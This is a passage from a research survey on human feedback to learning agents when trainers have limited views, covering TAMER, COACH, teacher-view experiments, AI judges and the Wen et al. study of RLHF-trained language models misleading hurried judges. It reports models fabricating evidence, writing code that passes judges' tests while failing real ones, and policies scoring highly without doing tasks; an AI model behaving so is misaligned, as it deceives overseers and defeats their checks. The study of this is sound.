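To measure what each person had taught, the researchers saved each learner's model after every 80 pieces, stopped it from learning, and had it play 20 games without the trainer. The score was the average number of lines cleared. This separates the quality of the teaching from the learner's luck during the lesson. However, it measures only what this algorithm learned from the feedback, and it can't show how the trainer would have handled later mistakes.

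Some of the researchers expected teachers to give less feedback once the learner looked good enough, while others expected teachers to be more attentive than critics. After 720 pieces, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their learners played.

This result is weak, because groups of this size can reliably detect only a large effect. For a comparison of two averages at the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

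(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/27 + 1/30) ≈ 0.74 standard deviations

A correction for small samples brings this to about 0.75. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium effect, the study would have missed it more than half the time. Finding an effect of that size reliably takes about 64 people per group.

Knox and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to address a possible objection that they had tested too few people. The factors favoured no difference by 4.28 to 1 for performance and 4.67 to 1 for the frequency of feedback. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence.

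But the alternative hypothesis in this calculation assigns a 50% chance to a difference greater than one standard deviation, so the result is much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. Even if the two groups had the same average score, the factor would have been only about 5. Working backwards from 4.28 gives a difference between the groups of about 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to nearly 0.7.

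Even if the groups' performance really didn't differ, this could mean either that both gave equally good feedback or that TAMER can cope with worse feedback. If critics really do as well as teachers, annotators may do no worse for not knowing what their labels are for, but that inference would need a larger study. It also concerns only the belief that the learner is learning, whereas a trainer with a poor view has false beliefs about what the learner did.

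### A learner that misbehaves when ignored

In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to give more feedback by having the learner play worse whenever feedback became rare. Seventy-nine people trained one of three kinds of learner:

- **Obedient (19 people):** the learner always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback.
- **Reactive (30 people):** the learner chose worse placements more often when its trainer had recently given less feedback.
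- **Yoked (30 people):** the learner misbehaved in the same way, but in response to the feedback record of a trainer in the reactive group.

The yoked group's learners misbehaved at rates set by the reactive group's trainers, so their own trainers couldn't prevent it by giving feedback. If the reactive learners alone had received more feedback, this would suggest that the link between silence and misbehaviour mattered, and not just the bad play.

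The reactive learner was very sensitive. Its measure of feedback gave each piece a fifth of the weight of the next, so if a trainer who had responded to every piece skipped one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2.

Across all the trainers, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between conditions, and the obedient learners played best. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose learners regularly cleared more than ten lines, reasoning that misbehaviour isn't noticeable in a learner that already plays badly. This left 10 reactive, 10 yoked and 16 obedient learners. In this subset, trainers of reactive learners gave more feedback than trainers of obedient ones, but the evidence for a difference was weak (only p < 0.1).

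Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour can increase feedback, but the evidence is weak. They selected people for the comparison by how well their training worked, which the misbehaviour itself may have affected. Scores were also sharply divided. In one test, 23 learners cleared at most one line, 47 cleared more than 100, and very few fell in between.

Misbehaviour didn't improve learning in any of the cases. The researchers suggest that feedback on bad placements helps the learner tell bad placements from worse ones, which doesn't help it choose the best, or that frustrated trainers gave poorer feedback.

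If trainers give more feedback when they see misbehaviour, they will presumably give less to a learner whose faults are hidden. A trainer with a poor view would then correct the learner least where it most needed correction, and the amount of feedback wouldn't reveal the problem. The experiment didn't test this, since every trainer could see the whole board.

### The same step, praised or punished

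TAMER assumes that people have a fairly stable opinion of each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a scripted learner, which follows a fixed program whatever the trainer does. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

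The dog made three trips. On the first two it was bad (it walked straight through the green), alright (it took a detour around the green) or good (it took the shortest safe route). On the third trip every dog took the detour. The researchers compared people's feedback on the first step of that trip:

| Dog's earlier trips | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
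| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and punish it otherwise. The "bad" and "alright" groups differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, although MacGlashan and colleagues don't report the number of participants. The "alright" and "good" groups didn't differ significantly. If people were only comparing the dog with its past, they should have given the harshest feedback to a good dog that had got worse.

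With a scripted learner, everyone judges the same step, so any difference in their feedback must come from what they saw or heard earlier. But the feedback has no effect on the learner, so the experiment can't test whether a teaching strategy works, and people may behave differently if they notice this.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

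A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the return if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), of about 1 and deserves praise, but that advantage falls to about −1 once the learner almost always takes the best action. Praise for the best action also shrinks towards zero as the learner comes to take it routinely.

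Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly. Praise makes an action more likely and punishment makes it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. With TAMER, praise can make an action less likely. The researchers trained a robot with TAMER to stay still near a ball by rewarding it many times in quick succession. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved away. This reward was weaker than the robot had predicted, so its predicted reward for staying fell below its predicted reward for moving.

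A wheeled robot trained with the COACH algorithm learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, using features of its camera image that the trainer couldn't see. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the experiment shows what the algorithm can do but not how well ordinary people would train it. The trainer could also see how the robot moved, so the experiment doesn't test feedback from someone with a poor view of the robot's behaviour.

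In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform suboptimally under three natural types of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three types.

A trainer who judges each step against the learner's usual behaviour needs to know what that behaviour is, and one with a poor view may get it wrong. In the example, a trainer who wrongly believed that the learner had mastered the best action would punish the middle one, even though it would be an improvement.

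In theory, COACH can tolerate some of these mistakes. Its formula lets the trainer subtract any amount from Q, as long as the amount is the same for every action in a given state. Misjudging the learner's general level therefore does no harm on average if the trainer still judges the actions' relative values correctly, but mistaking a bad action for a good one does. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiment did not test it.

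### Rewards as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, a member of the COACH team, worked with Cushman and other colleagues to study whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. A treat can give a dog a reason to repeat an action, or it can show the dog that the action was right. These two interpretations have different implications when a learner can collect rewards repeatedly by going around a loop.

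Suppose a dog needs four steps along a path to reach a house. Its owner gives 1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the day ends after ten steps or when the dog enters the house. Going straight there earns 4, but taking three steps forward, going back and forth three times and then entering earns 5.5. With no time limit, the dog would earn the most by never going in. A dog that reads each reward as "that was right" goes straight to the house. An owner who thought of rewards as incentives would prevent such loops, for example by punishing backward steps more heavily.

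In the first experiment, people watched 24 different dogs take one step each on a three-by-three grid with a path and a garden, and responded on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained a profitable loop. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the person had separately said that a dog would like that mixture of rewards and punishments.

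People taught in two main styles. Fifteen rewarded steps in the right direction, while 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even a backward one. In a follow-up with 80 people, it made no detectable difference whether the feedback scale ran from shocks to biscuits or from harsh scolding to strong praise.

Seeing one step from each dog can't show how people's teaching changes as a dog learns, so Ho and colleagues also used a scripted dog that improved from day to day. After two perfect days, feedback from 37 people on a six-step loop through the garden still averaged 0.67. After seven perfect days, feedback from another 41 people averaged 0.19, which isn't significantly different from zero. People still rewarded each correct step along the path, but less than before. This decline is what one would expect if people judge the learner against its current ability.

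Finally, 180 people trained live learners. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated it as evidence about which action was correct. All of them learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated reward as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. People didn't reduce their rewards for a correct step when the learner was exploiting those rewards. Simulated trainers who gave rewards only for reaching the house taught every type of learner, so the task was possible. Two more studies of 180 people, one without random moves by the learner and one with children in place of dogs, also found that learners that treated reward as evidence were easier to teach.

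*Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern for punishment between people. Participants expected costless punishments that communicated disapproval to work as well as costly ones.

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, used the speed of teaching to infer what people assume about learners. They recruited 791 people to teach a Q-learning dog to go right from any of four tiles in a row, with a house at the right-hand end. The dog started beside the house, so the trainer had to lure it away before it could learn what to do on the other tiles. An ideal teacher who knew everything about the dog would need 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's learning settings. So if people teach dogs with some settings faster than others, the difference reflects their assumptions about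 how the dog learns.

People did best with dogs that learned a lot from each reward and gave little weight to future rewards. A Q-learner that gives future rewards no weight treats each reward as feedback on its last action, so this result agrees with Ho and colleagues. The researchers sometimes also showed people how each possible reward would change the dog's internal estimates, but this helped only weakly.

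If feedback is a message, a trainer with a poor view is commenting on what they think happened, as the robot hand's evaluators did. The message may also convey little about how much better one outcome is than another, which the calculations for software installation depended on. Both points are inferences, but the evidence does show that a full view doesn't guarantee good feedback, since people kept rewarding the dogs while watching them go back and forth.

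### New studies of human trainers

Chuang and colleagues gave people accurate information about the learner, but their teaching improved little. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had more success by relating the information to what people were trying to do. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle game by showing it sets of three tokens. Participants also typed what they wanted the robot to learn, and a language model compared this with what the robot learned.

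Someone might want to teach a robot about shapes and colours but show it three colours and only two shapes. The robot learns only about colours, and the person gets mixed feedback. Teachers who got feedback based on their intentions did significantly better than those who got feedback on the robot's performance or none.

The mismatch score is the share of learned concepts that the teacher didn't intend, so it leaves out concepts the teacher intended but the robot didn't learn. In the example with shapes and colours, the robot failed to learn about shapes. The paper gives this example a score of 0.5, but its formula gives 0, which means a perfect match.

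The result suggests that a description of what happened may be more helpful to a trainer with a poor view if it is compared with what the trainer believes they saw or taught. But the two studies used tasks too different to compare directly, and neither examined hidden behaviour.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) has the learner model the teacher's beliefs. Thirty people each taught a virtual agent a sorting rule under three conditions. In one, the agent estimated what the teacher thought it believed and gave feedback based on how that differed from its actual beliefs. In the other two, the agent had no such model but could give additional feedback, either when the first agent would have done so or at random. These controls help separate the benefit of modelling the teacher from that of giving the teacher more feedback.

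In a within-subjects study, each person experiences every condition, so differences between people largely cancel out. With 30 people, a study like this can reliably detect a difference between two conditions of about 0.53 standard deviations of the within-person change. However, what someone learns while teaching one agent can affect how they teach the next.

The same idea might help a trainer who has misread the learner's behaviour, as long as the learner corrects the mistake without being asked. But ordinary RLHF can reward the learner for leaving the mistake uncorrected when it makes the learner look good.

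Trainers also need to know whether their feedback is working. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to this than to how agents learn from people. Its experiment personalises the agent by choosing from policies trained in advance, which gives the experimenter more control than live training but limits how the agent can change. A trainer who sees only part of the new behaviour might mistake a change in appearance for an improvement, much as evaluators did with the robot hand.

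Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, argue that live training can hide how people would naturally teach, because trainers keep adjusting to the learner's quirks. Instead of training a learner live, 34 people in their study watched videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and described after each video how they would help. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into themes.

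Many answers could not be expressed with a reward button. People wanted to give the robot a map or better sensors, take away some of the vases it might break, or leave it alone to learn. Some people suggested ways to prevent the robot's mistakes without commenting on the mistakes themselves. The study can't show whether any of this would work or whether people would really do it, and one researcher did most of the coding of the answers. Still, it suggests that a trainer who can't see properly might prefer to change the situation, while an interface that accepts only ratings would record a guess. OpenAI made such a change when it added lines to the robot hand's scene.

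*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that feedback can concern a single action, a mistaken idea of the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that a system shouldn't treat these as interchangeable.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips from a fixed collection and used the rating scale very unevenly. Some put only a single clip in certain categories. Using the same clips made their ratings comparable, but it meant they could not respond to the learner's progress. According to the paper, methods developed with simulated feedback may fail with real people. If raters have a poor view, a rarely used category could reflect their habits, or it could mean they never saw the behaviour it was meant for.

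One way to find out what a rating means is to ask for a reason. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of clips of a simulated off-road robot, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" to explain each choice. Supplementing the ordinary task reward with a reward model trained on human feedback raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

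Tags could also help identify a trainer's false beliefs when the trainer's view is poor. If someone tags a clip as preferred for its safe clearance, but the simulator shows that the robot scraped past an obstacle, the tag reveals a false belief as well as a preference. Nayak and colleagues didn't test this use, but it would provide some of the separate evidence about beliefs that comparison labels lack.

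## Experiments that change what the teacher can see

Experimenters can test directly how a limited view affects teaching by limiting it for some teachers and not for others. Few experiments have done this with people, and most of those trained robots to imitate demonstrations, so their results don't carry over directly to ratings and comparisons. In several of these experiments, people who saw less taught better.

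### A maze seen through the robot's sensors

In *Crowdsourcing for closed-loop control*, Osentoski, Crick and colleagues had 132 people from around the world steer a real robot through a maze over the internet, and collected 276 demonstrations. The robot could sense only collisions and the printed tags that served as landmarks. It judged its distance from a tag by the tag's apparent size. Some drivers saw live video, while others saw only a blue shape marking the position of any tag in the robot's field of view. Both groups had a map of the maze showing the tags, and their screens flashed red when the robot hit something.

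Drivers with video finished an average of 16 seconds sooner than drivers who saw only tags. This was 36.3% faster, which implies times of about 28 and 44 seconds. But the drivers with video crashed 1.15 times per demonstration, compared with 0.45 for the others. The researchers suggest that the faster drivers had less time to react, and that the video may have been more delayed.

The researchers then used the demonstrations to train decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests on what the robot senses. They varied the share of the demonstrations that each tree learned from and ran 1,320 trials on the robot. A trial succeeded if the robot stopped facing the final tag, less than 0.4 metres away. The robot did better after learning from the tag-only drivers, mainly when it had few examples. The same was true over 900 trials in a second maze with the same order of tags and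 turns but different angles and corridor lengths.

The likely reason is that drivers with video acted on things the robot couldn't sense. Suppose no tag is in view. A driver with video goes forward if the corridor is open and turns if a wall is ahead, but the robot senses the same thing in both cases. If drivers went forward 60 times and turned 40 times, the tree will always go forward and be wrong 40% of the time. A driver who sees only tags can't tell the two cases apart either, so they need a rule the robot can also follow, such as turning until a tag appears.

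Other explanations are possible. The tag-only drives had fewer crashes and lasted about 57% longer, so each may have supplied more data. Osentoski and colleagues don't say how they assigned people to the two displays, and report the robot's success rates as curves without a statistical test.

The experiment reduced what the teacher could see from more than the robot saw to roughly the same. It therefore shows the value of a shared view, but it did not test teachers who see less than the learner. The video drivers' extra information also seems to have acted mostly as noise, since the difference was largest with few examples.

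### Matching the two views

Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, found a similar effect with small robots that push boxes into a bin. An operator drove one robot among several others, either watching the whole arena or seeing only the robot's own camera feed. Each policy learned from about an hour of driving. Every policy they compared did substantially better when trained on the camera-only demonstrations, although the operator had less information about where the boxes and other robots were. One well-practised person gave all the demonstrations, so the result may partly reflect that person's habits.

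Designers of remote-control systems have their own reasons to match the operator's view to the robot's. *Open-TeleVision* (2024) points out that the robot's arms can block the view of someone standing nearby, who also can't be sure that the robot's camera has captured what the policy will need. Its system streams three-dimensional video from the robot's head to the operator. *ARCap* (2024) instead gives people visual and haptic warnings while they record demonstrations. Most of its 20 participants said the warnings helped them improve how they collected data.

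*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied both what the teacher saw and what the learner saw. Eighteen novices controlled a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand's real shape, which blocked part of the scene. Six saw the hand as 11 coloured points, and six saw the same points with colour only on the thumb and index finger. The researchers then trained two types of policy on each set of demonstrations. One type received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the hand's joint positions, and the other received only the 11 hand points and two points on the mug.

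| What the novices saw | Successful demonstrations out of 600 | Policy with the scan | Policy with the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shape of the hand | 320 | 48% | 56% |
| All points coloured | 352 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger coloured | 441 | 46% | 57% |

The last two columns show how often the policy put the mug in the box within 20 seconds. Each training run used 100 successful demonstrations, so the differences between groups aren't due to the number of demonstrations. The demonstrations in the bottom row led to the lowest success rate for one policy and the highest for the other.

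The ranking is uncertain because only a percentage point separates the top and bottom rows in the last column. The change within the bottom row is more convincing because it averaged 11 points and appeared in all five training runs, although those runs drew on the same six people. The two policies also differed in architecture, not only in input. Still, the results suggest that judging the quality of a demonstration requires knowing what the learner will see.

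### Giving the teacher less than the learner

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tested teachers who saw less than the learner. Twenty volunteers played a video game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. They played each level once with the whole maze visible and once with everything hidden except a small area around the mouse. The recordings showed the whole maze in both cases, so the learner saw all of it even when its teacher had not.

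Players with the restricted view took 52 steps per level on average, compared with 29 for players with the full view. But in new mazes, a learner trained on 2,000 restricted-view games scored 6.37, while one trained on 2,000 full-view games on the same 100 levels scored 3.35. To check whether the longer games helped just because they supplied more data, the researchers trained another learner on 4,608 full-view games, which contained slightly more steps in total. It scored only 3.65.

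A player who sees the whole maze goes straight to the cheese, and a learner can reproduce this on the training levels by memorising them. A player with a restricted view has to search, and searching also works in mazes the learner has never seen. Zisselman and colleagues prove a bound on how far an imitator falls short of the best policy on new tasks. One term in it is proportional to

√(I / m)

where m is the number of tasks demonstrated and I measures how much information about the particular task the demonstrator uses. Halving I reduces this term as much as demonstrating twice as many tasks. Another term grows if the restricted view leads the demonstrator to choose worse actions.

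The researchers also taught a robot arm to fit pegs into matching holes, acting as the teachers themselves. They added random noise to the teacher's video, or masked the shape of the hole, while the learner received clear images. The robot learned from demonstrations with a square and a star, and they tested it on two new shapes:

| Teacher's video | Teacher's success | Robot's success, plus | Robot's success, ellipse |
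|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Shape of the hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Some noise helped a great deal, but at the highest noise level the teacher often failed and most of the benefit disappeared. Zisselman and colleagues note that each task may need a different restriction and that they have no general way to choose one.

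These results don't imply that people would give better ratings with a worse view. In the maze, the restricted view hid the route but not whether the mouse had reached the cheese, and the researchers kept only successful games. By contrast, the evaluators of OpenAI's robot hand could watch the whole movement but couldn't tell whether it ended in a grasp.

### Robots that allow for the teacher's viewpoint

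A restricted view can do more harm if it hides part of the goal. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a teacher who says a structure is finished because they can't see that one part is still loose. A robot that can see the loose part may conclude that fastening it isn't part of the task.

Their humanoid robot, Leonardo, deals with this by interpreting each demonstration twice:

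1. **Record what the robot sees.** The robot updates its own beliefs with everything its sensors detect.
2. **Work out what the teacher can see.** The software checks whether each object is in the teacher's field of view and whether a known barrier blocks it.
3. **Record what the teacher believes.** A separate set of beliefs receives only the information that the teacher could have seen, as it would appear from the teacher's position.
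4. **Infer the goal from each set.** If the two goals differ, the robot asks which one the teacher meant.

If the teacher sees that a button is on, and the button then turns off behind a barrier, the robot records that the button is off but that the teacher still believes it is on. The robot tracks the teacher's beliefs with hand-written rules, while the belief matrix represents them with probabilities.

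In the demonstration, a person taught Leonardo to turn on all the buttons, but barriers hid two of the four from the teacher. Once the visible buttons were on, every button the teacher could see was on, which suggested that the goal was to turn on all of them. The robot could also see the two that were still off, which suggested that the goal was to turn on only the buttons both could see. Leonardo pointed to a hidden button with a questioning look. The person removed the barrier and confirmed that the button was part of the task, so the robot learned the right goal from an incomplete demonstration.

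Berlin, Gray and colleagues (2006), in *Perspective Taking*, tested whether people interpret demonstrations in this way. In one task, a teacher put pegs in every hole they could see. A blue block with an empty hole stood behind a barrier, where only the student could see it. The lesson could be "fill every hole" or "fill every hole except the blue one". Twenty people learned from a teacher sitting opposite them, and 21 saw photographs of the same demonstrations without the teacher. The table shows how many people chose the rule that fitted the teacher's viewpoint:

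| Rule | Teacher present (of 20) | Photographs only (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Fill every hole | 6 | 1 |
| Mark only red and green blocks | 16 | 7 |
| Turn a row of building shapes to face the student | 12 | 0 |
| Turn the word "LiT" to face the student | 14 | 0 |

All four differences were highly significant, but the evidence is weakest for the task with the hidden block. Thirteen of the 20 people with a teacher followed some other rule on that task, and they showed little agreement with one another. The photograph group also answered by choosing a picture instead of handling blocks, so the teacher's presence wasn't the only difference between the groups.

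A simulated version of Leonardo, given the same lessons, learned "fill every hole" when it took the teacher's viewpoint into account and "all but blue" when it didn't. However, the researchers had programmed it to prefer the teacher's interpretation and had given it the teacher's exact viewpoint. The test therefore shows that the method can work when the learner knows what the teacher sees. A teacher might also remember a hidden block and leave it empty on purpose, so asking would be safer than assuming the teacher had overlooked it.

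*MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, corrects for a different kind of error, a person's tendency to steer too late or too sharply. Each person first corrects the steering of a simulated car on 16 prepared drives for which the best corrections are already known. The system learns that person's tendency from these drives and adjusts their later corrections. This depends on the person making similar errors on every task. It couldn't reveal an obstacle that the person never sees, because they would steer the same way whether or not it was there.

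Teachers may also be unable to see what the learner has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a physical robot uses its gaze to show which action it thinks should come next. Two user studies found that this can improve both people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot can do. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) found that replays of situations people had already taught were not enough to guide them, and that they also needed to see how well the learner handled new ones.

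### Judging from one camera

There seem to be no experiments that restrict what people can see when they rate robots and then measure what the robots learn. There also seem to be none that delay a trainer's view. The robot hand reported by OpenAI is still the clearest case. AI judges provide some indirect evidence, because researchers can show them the same behaviour from several cameras.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a robot that put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from a camera on the robot's wrist, which showed only the front of the drawer. Another judge, PRIMO-R1, gave it 1.00 from the front and 0.33 from the wrist, while a third gave a higher score from the wrist. Claude Opus 5.5 could also score too high from a wrist camera, as in a different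 run where it gave full marks to a robot that had put a product in the wrong basket.

*FailBench* (2026) reports cases in which an AI judge resolved ambiguous views in the robot's favour. In one case, a robot's gripper seemed to be holding some grapes when seen from one camera, but two other cameras showed the grapes still on the table. The judge received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. More views do help on average. The reward model in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) judged whether tasks were complete with 83.9% accuracy from one view and 92.8% from several, so the extra views more than halved its error rate.

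The direction of the judge's errors matters for training. A judge that assumes success when it can't see may encourage deceptive inflation, while one that withholds credit may lead the learner to waste effort on staying in view, which is overjustification.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained on rewards from models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro learned to score highly without doing the task. Training with any one of these or other existing judges led to success on fewer than 10 of 40 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that the researchers had trained for this purpose. The researchers attribute the failures to partial views and unfamiliar scenes, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. People with the same view might not make the same mistakes as an AI judge.

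### A two-by-two experiment

To test ratings directly, an experimenter could vary the trainer's view and the learner's view separately. Suppose a simulated robot has to put a bottle opener in a drawer and close it, while people compare pairs of clips. One camera shows the front of the drawer and another shows the inside. The trainer and the learner can each have both cameras or only the front one:

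| | Learner has both cameras | Learner has the front camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainer has both cameras** | Both see everything | Trainer sees more, like the drivers with video |
| **Trainer has the front camera** | Trainer sees less, as with the robot hand | Shared view, like the tag-only drivers |

The simulator would record whether the opener was in the drawer and how long the robot took. After each comparison, trainers would say whether they thought the opener was in the drawer in each clip. The experimenter would then have the true outcome, the trainer's belief and the comparison label for every clip.

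If a restricted view makes feedback merely noisy, more labels should bring the learner closer to the one whose trainer saw everything. If it makes feedback misleading, more labels should make the robot better at looking successful. These made-up results for a learner with both cameras and a trainer with one show the difference:

| Labels | Noisy feedback: true success | Noisy feedback: success the trainer believes in | Misleading feedback: true success | Misleading feedback: success the trainer believes in |
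|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| 8,000 | 78% | 78% | 40% | 90% |

A constant gap between the trainer's beliefs and the truth would be harmless, so the important sign is a widening gap while true success falls. With overjustification, the robot might keep reopening the drawer to show the opener to the front camera, which would make the trainer's beliefs more accurate but the task slower. The experimenter should therefore also compare the true return, including time, with the return when the trainer and the robot both have both cameras.

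A further control would separate the effect of the number of wrong labels from the effect of their pattern. Suppose 20% of the labels from trainers with one camera favour the worse clip. The experimenter could randomly reverse labels from trainers with both cameras until 20% of those are wrong too. If learners trained on the two sets do equally well, the restricted view has only added noise. If the learner trained on the one-camera labels does worse and chooses behaviour that looks better than it is, the pattern of mistakes has misled it.

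Varying the learner's view shows whether the harm depends on the learner having information that the trainer lacks. The trainer's missing camera might lower true success by 40 points when the learner can see inside the drawer, but by only 5 when it can't. That would suggest the learner is using the extra information to exploit what the trainer can't see. But similar losses in both cases wouldn't rule out misleading feedback, because a learner with only the front camera could still learn to close an empty drawer every time.

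The experiment would need to assign trainers to a view at random, with about 64 in each group to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. At first, the same labels could train both types of learner, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues trained two types of policy on the same demonstrations. Later, each learner would need new labels on its own behaviour, because trainers can't reward a trick that doesn't appear in any of their clips.

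## A language-model experiment with hurried human judges, and its reanalysis

The proposed drawer experiment varies two views, the trainer's and the robot's. Training a language model involves a third, because the reward model that stands in for people has its own input. A dispute about a widely cited experiment centres on this third view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models and gave paid judges a few minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The judges approved far more wrong answers after the training than before it, although the models had become hardly more accurate. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. That December, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in a reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the reward model in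 the reading task was never given the stories that the questions were about.

### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task uses QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the learner had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task uses APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

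Asking people to judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic rewards. They suspected that such rewards would share people's weaknesses. A learner that exploited the reward might then also fool people who had taken no part in the training. They tried three rewards:

- **A task-specific reward model for reading.** It learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments. Khan and others had collected these for a 2024 study of debate, with no time limit.
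- **A general reward model for reading.** It learned from 38,716 comparisons that users made on Chatbot Arena.
- **Two easy tests for programming.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for that problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward contains no human labels, but it imitates how people check code. In a pilot, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test rule correlated with judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

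### What the judges approved

The reading judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes and saw the question, both options, the learner's argument and the whole story. Reading the whole story would take about 15 minutes, so they could only look things up in it. The programming judges were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

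Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers had dismissed 10 of the 45 people they first hired for reading and 10 of the 20 for programming, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. The results therefore come from people who were short of time but fairly conscientious.

Each judge rated their confidence that the answer was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges approved. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the figures before and after RLHF refer to the same questions.

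| Task and training reward | False-positive rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

The paper's headline figures, 24.1% and 18.3%, are the percentage-point increases in the first and last rows. With the task-specific reward model, judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

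The share of wrong verdicts rose in all three settings. More persuasive arguments alone don't explain this, because judges would also have approved more of the right answers, which would have offset some of the damage. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

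The effect is reported more precisely than the data justify. The sampling procedure implies that both versions got about 100 questions wrong in each setting, so each rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Still, the share of judges who got worse ranged from 71% in the first setting to 90% in the programming setting. The programming result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), which is unsurprising with ten judges.

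Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models misled people. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, or cited evidence irrelevant to the question. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

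The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

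### What the reward model and the learner could not see

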